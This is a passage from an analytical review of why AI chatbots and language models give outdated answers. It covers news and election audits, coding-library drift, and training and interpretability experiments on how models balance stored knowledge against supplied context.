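Other accounts of the same failure are harder to use as evidence. Around January 5, a journalist for Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok about Maduro's capture and found most of them accurate. But Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* describes a chatbot that took a month to concede an earlier point and, on the same day, insisted that Maduro was still president and in Caracas.

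The blogger had mentioned the capture only in passing, so the chatbot may have lacked information about it, but that doesn't explain why it denied the capture so confidently. The case for over-trust would be much stronger if the conversation already contained a news report of the capture.

Screenshots often leave out details such as earlier messages, the user's standing instructions, the version of the model and whether search was available. They also don't show how often the failure occurs. If a service answered 50 million questions about recent events in a month and denied a real event once in every 100,000 answers, it would produce 500 denials, enough for a steady supply of screenshots. WIRED's test was small, but it put the same question to several services under stated conditions and reported successes as well as failures.

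### An audit of news answers

The best-documented audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each question in a new conversation. They took the questions from topics their audiences had searched for, and did not choose them to provoke mistakes. The 271 journalists who graded the answers did not know which assistant had written them, and judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

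Of the 2,709 graded answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. The study describes outdated information as one of the most common problems but doesn't give its share. Apart from misquotations, the journalists recorded significant factual errors in 464 answers (17%), so the share of seriously misleading outdated answers should be roughly 17% at most. It was probably much lower, because the 464 also include invented facts and misread sources.

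Other features of the design could have raised or lowered the error rate. The broadcasters told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which may have led the assistants to old or unsuitable pages. But the broadcasters also finalized the questions well in advance, so fewer were about breaking news than people's real questions would be. They also temporarily removed the technical blocks that keep some assistants off their websites.

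The individual cases are more useful than the totals for separating over-trust from other causes. The table includes details from a companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025).

| Assistant | Outdated answer | Evidence in the answer or its cited source |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Pope Francis is the current pope | A cited source had the correct information |
| Copilot | Pope Francis is the current pope | The answer itself said that he died in April 2025 |
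| Gemini | Donald Trump's re-election is only a possibility | The cited White House page had the correct information |
| Copilot | NATO has 30 members and Sweden has not joined | The cited article, from 2023, was out of date |

Copilot's answer about NATO is the clearest case of a different fault, relying too much on its context. It accurately followed an outdated article, as an agent does when it relies on an old search result. In another answer, Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 BBC article.

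ChatGPT's answer about the pope and Gemini's about Trump look more like over-trust, because the cited sources contained the correct facts. But a citation doesn't prove that the model had read the relevant passage. ChatGPT also cited Wikipedia's unrelated article on the Finnish broadcaster Yle, so its citations were not a reliable record of what it had used. Determining whether these were cases of over-trust would require a log of the text that the search tool gave each model.

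Copilot's answer about the pope doesn't depend on a citation in this way. Copilot had access to the information that Francis had died, whether from its weights or from a web page, and still called him the current pope. It may not have had the name of his successor, Leo XIV, but that would explain only why it didn't name Leo. The remaining explanations are that the stored description of Francis as pope overrode the newer fact, or that Copilot copied two statements without reconciling them. Repeating the question with an invented official whose death appears in a document would help separate these explanations, because the model would have no stored description of that official.

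Each question produced up to 92 answers, and the study describes only three that named Francis as the current pope, though there may have been others. Assistants made similar errors about other offices. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* notes that ChatGPT still called Olaf Scholz Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz took office.

Gemini also rejected a correct premise, as ChatGPT did in WIRED's test. Two NASA astronauts had spent more than nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that science fiction films might have confused the user. Gemini correctly said that no astronauts were stranded at the time, since the two had already returned, so an outdated fact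 doesn't explain the mistake. It answered a question about the present when RTP had asked about the past, and treated the mismatch as the user's error.

The EBU study tested versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it can't show how current models behave. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% in December 2024 to 25% in mid-2025, but with samples of 362 and 237 answers, the difference could be due to chance. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still relied on the 2025 figures.

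### Voting information in late 2026

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a more recent audit of how ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search answered questions about the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the audit's second set of interim results, based on 151,872 answers about 63 closely contested races.

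In October, 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR, 2026). The rate of wrong or outdated answers was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

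The published percentages combine outdated answers with other errors, so they don't show how often answers were outdated. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. It could have remembered the deadlines of an earlier election, found an old web page or misread a current one. The audit counted 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer. This suggests the services usually searched the web, so failing to search is unlikely to explain most of the errors, although some services could have cited far fewer sources than the average.

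Claude had the highest error rate in this audit but gave one of the better answers in WIRED's test, so a single question is a poor way to rank chatbots. The audit does indicate that outdated or inaccurate answers were still common in late 2026, even with search. *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, a September feature in Tom's Guide, made the same complaint about the chatbots of the time. Neither source shows whether the newest models still insist on the wrong year or treat real search results as fiction.

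### Outdated coding advice

Coding assistants can give outdated advice because software libraries, the ready-made code that programmers build on, change between versions. The cause is often easier to establish than it is for outdated answers about news, because a project's files usually list the library versions it uses. In an invented example, version 3 of a library called Tidemark renames the function open_chart to load_chart, but an assistant asked to open a chart still writes open_chart.

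If version 3 appeared after the training cutoff and the context doesn't mention the change, ignorance is enough to explain the mistake. A project file that lists "Tidemark 3" doesn't contain the new name, but it gives the assistant a reason to look up the documentation. If the documentation is in the context and the assistant still writes open_chart, over-trust becomes a more likely explanation. The researcher would then have to check the rest of the project, because the assistant may have copied the name from older files. The old name might also be correct if the project has to keep using version 2.

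The recovery test also works here, with the version number in place of a date. The researcher asks how to open a chart in Tidemark 3, without putting any documentation in the context. If the assistant writes load_chart, its weights already contained the new name, and it defaulted to the older one when the question didn't mention a version.

When a program calls a function that no longer exists, it usually stops with an error message, which shows the assistant its mistake without anyone having to look for it. But developers often keep an old function working for a while after they introduce its replacement. Code that calls the old function then still runs, and the user and the assistant may not notice that it is outdated.

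Names of AI models can go out of date in the same way. An assistant writing a program to call a language model may choose an old model because it has never learned of a newer one. This is ignorance that a search would have fixed. If the user has written the newer name and the assistant replaces it with an old one, the assistant has overruled correct information in its context. Gemini treated the names of real models as speculation in its reasoning about GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, which shows how this could happen.

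Files that change during a conversation cause a different problem. Another reader of the published Gemini excerpts said that after they corrected a document and pasted in the new version, Gemini insisted that the old errors were still there. The earlier version was still part of the conversation. If the account is accurate, Gemini's mistake came mostly from outdated context rather than parametric knowledge.

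### What developers say about search and dates

Developers describe web search as the remedy for training cutoffs, but they promise different things. The Tow Center quotes OpenAI's marketing, which says ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask". Perplexity says its content comes from the web in real time, and Anthropic's documentation says its search tool gives Claude access to web content from after its cutoff. ChatGPT therefore chose badly when it did not search for news of Maduro, while Perplexity's answer contradicted the company's description of its product.

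The Tow Center argues that a chatbot's failure to search when asked a plain question about current events is a product defect. In its view, warning people that chatbots may give outdated answers puts the responsibility on users, who can't see or control how the service handles their questions. This argument seems right for services that advertise current answers. It is weaker for a model with search switched off, like the one Karpathy first used, though even that model's answers could have included the date its information ended.

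Telling a model today's date is an easy precaution, but it isn't always enough. In the Gemini excerpts, the model treated the date as part of a test. One reader of the excerpts proposed also teaching models to expect that their knowledge may be many months old by the time people use them, and that search results will therefore contain surprising news.

An experiment could compare this explanation with a prompt that gives only the date. It would need both true and false search results, because a model that has learned to expect surprises might also accept surprising claims that are false.

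## Experiments on training and on the inside of the network

The experiments described so far vary what a trained model reads or what it is told about an answer. Other researchers change the training or the network itself, then check whether the model relies less on its parametric knowledge. This requires access to the weights, so most of them use open models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

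### Reliance on context that rises and then falls

Instruction tuning should teach a model to use the text a user supplies. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tuned the base models Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three instruction datasets and tested them repeatedly during training. The tests used biographies of real people with altered details, passages about invented world events, and instructions to end a famous quotation with the wrong word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

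As Llama 2 was trained on one collection of examples, the share of its answers that followed the context rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell back to about 35%. The other models and collections showed the same rise and fall. The fall often began well before the model had seen every training example once. Its scores on ordinary tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading were still improving at that point, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have noticed the fall.

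Goyal and colleagues first checked whether tuning had simply taught the models more facts. They removed every example that mentioned a country or its capital, then tested the model with passages that gave false capitals. Its reliance on the passages still fell. It also fell when they kept only the examples that came with a context, about 30% of the collection, and even when they trained the model on SQuAD, a reading test in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

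They argue that a model doesn't need the context for many of these examples. If a passage says that someone called Emmy played the violin, the model has to read it to say which instrument she played, but if it says the same of Einstein, the model can answer from memory. Early in training, the model makes larger errors on examples like Emmy's, which lead to larger adjustments of the weights, so it learns to read the context. Once it can do that, most of the remaining adjustments come from examples like Einstein's, where it can reduce its error further by relying on memory. Goyal and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer network.

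They also tested the explanation by removing the 25% of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context. Reliance on context then barely fell. The smaller collection can't explain this, because the collection with only 30% of the examples still produced the fall. This is good evidence that the suspected examples cause the fall, since it arises in ordinary training and nearly disappears without them.

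The passages were false, so the fall isn't itself over-trust. But the tuning could lead to over-trust, because it gives memory more weight for agreeing with the training passages, whether or not memory is reliable. Memory would keep that weight after a fact had changed. A model tuned in this way could still answer from memory when given the notice that Tomas Lind now directs the port of Ellery.

Llama 2 also ended slightly above where it started, so tuning undid most of the improvement but did not leave the model relying more on its memory than the base model did. Finished assistants can still rely substantially on context, as *Three Regimes* showed with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

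Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that models became worse at using supplied text after tuning. In the 2024 version of the paper, they argue that the models learned to give the user's text less weight because few instructions in any of the three collections they examined depended on a context. Marking context-dependent instructions with a special token during training taught the models to pay more attention to the context whenever the token was present.

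One remedy is to add training examples in which the passage contradicts the model's memory, as *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) does. Goyal and colleagues tried this with false passages, adding one example for every ten in the original collection. The model then followed the altered biographies more often but did no better with the quotations. The added training also lowered its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, from 76% to 62%.

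### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can gain a point but never lose one, so a model scores best by guessing whenever it is unsure. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

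Suppose two models take a 100-question test and both know 70 of the answers. On the other 30, one model answers "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 6 right. The table shows their total scores under different penalties for a wrong answer.

| Response to the other 30 questions | No penalty | 1-point penalty | 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| A guess | 76 | 52 | 4 |

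If p is the probability that an answer is right and L is the penalty for a wrong one, answering is worthwhile when the expected score is above zero:

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 3, it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* how this scoring can discourage a useful precaution. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition, each model answered twice, compared its two answers and declined to answer if they differed. This reduced errors in all four models, but also reduced right answers. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy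 would reject the precaution. With one point off for each wrong answer, Grok 4's average score would have risen from 0.02 to 0.21.

The models were also overconfident when they knew how the test was scored. When the researchers described scoring rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models declined to answer more often. But without the precaution, they still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored better by declining every question.

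The experiment shows what the scoring rewards, but not that the scoring made the models overconfident. Showing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also says that evaluations don't directly cause false statements, though they encourage guessing. The loss of calibration that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found after instruction tuning fits the argument, but other parts of that training could have caused it.

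The account by Goyal and colleagues predicts over-trust, because it describes training that makes a model rely more on memory and less on the context. The scoring argument predicts only overconfidence, because a guess earns the same point whether it comes from the weights or from a document, and a model scores best by using the right answer when the context contains it. Scoring could therefore explain why a model names Ana Ruiz without caution when it has nothing to read, but not why it would still name Ruiz after reading the notice about Lind. An outdated answer key would be an exception, since it would reward the old name and penalise the new one.

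### Signs of ignorance and error inside the network

A model can give a wrong answer whether or not the right one is stored in its parameters, and a user may not be able to tell the two cases apart. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, looked for a difference between these cases inside three open models. They asked each question six times without supplying documents. They treated the right answer as unknown to the model if it never appeared and as known if it appeared every time, and they set aside questions with mixed results.

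They then repeated the known questions with different prompts, some asking for accuracy and others beginning with wrong answers to other questions. The models got between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt. Gemma 2 9B, for example, had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but called it a pentagon when told to be factual and precise.

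A further instruction to be accurate corrected 9% to 51% of the errors the model made when it knew the answer, but at most 3.2% of the errors it made when it didn't. Some of this difference probably came from how the researchers chose the questions. They knew the model had the answer because it had given that answer under a slightly different prompt, so changing the prompt again would often bring it back.

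The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the models' activations to separate correct answers, errors due to ignorance and errors made despite knowing the answer. It was right about 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The activations contain some information about why an answer is wrong, but not enough to diagnose a single answer with confidence. A classifier trained on one model may not work on another, because models often make errors on different questions even when they know the answers. Of the known answers that at least one of two models got wrong, only 10% to 36% were wrong in both.

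A model that answers wrongly despite knowing the right answer isn't necessarily over-trusting its parametric knowledge. Both answers came from its weights, and no document contradicted it. When earlier wrong answers in the prompt caused the error, the model relied too much on its context. The label "ignorant" may also be wrong in some cases, because adding a date to the question might get the model to give the correct answer even if it never did in the six attempts.

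### Turning down feed-forward layers

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The first consists of attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. If the context says that Tomas Lind directs the port, a head can carry "Lind" forward to the point where the model writes its answer. The second part, the feed-forward layer, processes each word separately. It contains thousands of units that respond to particular patterns and add something to the result:

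FFN(x) = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Here x stands for the activations for one word, aⱼ is how strongly unit j responds to them, and vⱼ is what that unit adds. Units that respond to the port of Ellery might together make "Ruiz" more probable. Researchers therefore regard feed-forward layers as the main store of facts, although some attention heads also draw on memory.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, tested whether weakening some feed-forward layers would make Llama 3 8B follow documents more closely. They first asked the model questions without documents and kept those it answered the same way in at least half of its attempts. They then selected about 7,300 questions for which two other language models judged that an accurate document contradicted that answer. These questions test correction with true documents and fairly stable wrong memories, which most earlier experiments lacked.

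Even before Huang and colleagues changed the model, it usually followed a correct document that contradicted its wrong remembered answer. It gave the document's answer in 63.4% of cases and the remembered answer in only 10.9%. Most of its other responses matched neither.

Huang and colleagues chose which layers to weaken by comparing questions on which the model's remembered answer disagreed with the document to questions on which it agreed. In layers 20 to 29, more feed-forward units were active when the two disagreed. They associate this activity with unfaithful answers, meaning answers that contradict the document. But they had sorted the questions by the answers the model gave without a document, so the extra activity might mean that the remembered answer is wrong, not that the model is ignoring the document.

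The full method switches off eight of the model's feed-forward layers and fine-tunes it to prioritize documents. The percentages in the table are averages over six sets of questions.

| Version of the model | Document's answer | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Fine-tuned only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Chosen layers switched off only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Both | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuned, random feed-forward layers switched off | 67.7 | 7.2 |
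| Fine-tuned, attention switched off in some layers | 68.4 | 6.8 |

The full method raised the share of answers that followed the document by 6.2 points. Fine-tuning alone produced almost all of this gain, and also switching off the chosen layers lowered the share of remembered answers by only another 0.8 points. Switching off the chosen layers worked slightly better than switching off random ones.

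Without fine-tuning, switching these layers off made the model much worse at predicting the correct answer even when it was given the document, with perplexity rising from 7.35 to 46.89. The layers evidently help the model use a document as well as recall facts.

The passages in a second benchmark, ConFiQA, are false by design, so the gain of 54.6 points there, from 15.2% to 69.8%, means that the model repeated false answers far more often. The unchanged model had followed 63% of the true documents and 15% of the false ones. After the treatment, it followed about 70% of both. The comparison is rough, because the two benchmarks use different questions and a different prompt alone could greatly raise the rate on ConFiQA. Still, the unchanged model seems to have had some ability to tell true documents from false ones, and the treatment removed most of it.

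### Shifting the balance between memory and context

CK-PLUG, a method by Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, leaves the weights alone and changes the probabilities from which a model chooses each word. It calculates these probabilities once with the document and once without it, then compares their entropy, H. Entropy is low when one word is much more probable than the rest and high when many words are about equally probable:

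confidence gain = H(without document) − H(with document)

A negative result means that the document has made the model less certain, which CK-PLUG treats as a sign of conflict. It then gives each likely word x a new score, set by a number α between 0 and 1. The rule simplifies to:

score(x) = (2α − 1) × log p(x | question) + (1 − α) × log p(x | document and question)

At α = 0.5, the first term disappears, so the words keep the ranking they had with the document. At α = 1, only memory counts. At α = 0, memory counts against a word, which penalises the answers the model would have given without the document.

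*Parameters vs. Context* reports tests with passages that contained false answers. The table gives results, in percent, for Llama 3 8B on questions from Google searches.

| Setting | False answer from the document | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 43.9 | 34.1 |
| α = 0 (favours the document) | 63.5 | 7.3 |
| α = 1 (memory only) | 22.5 | 57.6 |

Favouring the document raised the share of false answers the model repeated by about 20 percentage points. Favouring memory lowered it by about as much, but would make the model less accurate when the documents are good. On questions from the same source, the model answered 32.1% correctly without documents and 45.2% with real Wikipedia passages.

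CK-PLUG can also set α automatically, from how certain the model is in each case:

α = H(with document) / (H(without document) + H(with document))

The method acts only when the document has made the model less certain, so H(with document) is the larger of the two entropies. The automatic α is therefore always above 0.5, and this version can move the model towards its memory but never towards the document.

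When four models did four kinds of factual task with real Wikipedia passages, making them rely more on their memory raised accuracy in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 6.4 points, and lowered it in the other four by at most 1.4. If these models had generally given their memory too much weight, this change should have made them less accurate. The result is some evidence against over-trust, although retrieved passages are often irrelevant and the tests were not designed around facts that had changed.

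Outdated facts would be a harder case for the automatic version, because the more strongly the model predicts the old name from memory, the more weight the formula gives that name. Suppose a model strongly predicts "Ruiz", with an entropy of 0.2, and the notice about Lind raises the entropy to 0.8. Then α is 0.8, and the formula multiplies the memory term by 0.6 and the document term by 0.2.

### Training recall away

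The models that Cohen and Lechtenbörger trained on anonymised text have far fewer stored facts that could compete with a document. Software replaced most names in the training text with labels such as PERSON184, and the same label refers to someone different in each document. When someone uses the model, the software also replaces names in the questions and documents, then puts the real names back into the answer. Each model had a counterpart of the same design, trained on the same text with the names left in.

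Removing names from the training text lowered the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters from 34.7% to 3.9% on a test of factual recall without documents, but raised it from 43.2% to 48.5% when the context contained the relevant evidence. In a larger training run, the anonymised model scored 44.9% on the search questions with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, compared with 35.7% for the model trained with names, and it declined to answer more often. Randomly corrupting the training text produced only marginal gains, so the improvement depended on removing the names.

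This suggests that stored facts interfere with reading, at least in small models. But the labels may also make the task easier, because a label that begins with PERSON marks a possible answer to a question about who did something. Cohen and Lechtenbörger report that the general pattern held when they varied the anonymisation, but the gain may not be due only to reduced interference from memory.

When given a search tool, the anonymised model also searched on more of the search questions than its twin (56% compared with 41%). It answered the other 44% directly, even though it could recall very few facts about named people and places. Trust in stored facts is unlikely to explain those skipped searches, so a weak habit of searching may explain more of them.

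The main experiments covered incomplete and noisy evidence but not deliberately false documents, which anonymisation would probably make harder to detect. If a document states that London is the capital of France, the model receives something like "PLACE1 is the capital of PLACE2", which it can't check against the knowledge in its weights. An ordinary model might detect the error, but a model given anonymised text would depend on someone else to check its sources.

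### From a remedy to a cause

A change to a network can make a model follow documents more often, whatever made it ignore them before. For example, CK-PLUG penalises remembered words, which can move almost any model towards a document, including a model that already gives its memory the right weight. Its success therefore shows that the balance between memory and documents can be adjusted, but doesn't show that the model relied too much on memory beforehand.

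The filtering experiment by Goyal and colleagues is better evidence of a cause, because removing part of an ordinary training process nearly eliminated the effect. Switching off layers is less informative, since those layers do several jobs. Hossain and colleagues' patching of outdated answers is similarly limited, because activations from the last layers already contain much of the answer.

Any intervention also needs to be tested with both true and false documents, because it may only make the model trust whatever it reads more, as ParamMute seems to have done. Li and colleagues got a better result for the opposite fault, in which a model gives up correct answers too easily. One instruction they tested protected the model's correct answers without making it reject more valid corrections.

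To find out whether training causes over-trust in outdated facts, researchers could tune two copies of a base model, one with and one without passages that repeat facts the model learned in pretraining. They could then give both copies accurate notices of recent changes, along with false notices about facts that had not changed. If only the copy tuned on the repeated passages kept giving outdated answers after reading the accurate notices, and both copies rejected the false notices equally often, the result would directly support Goyal and colleagues' explanation as it applies to outdated facts.
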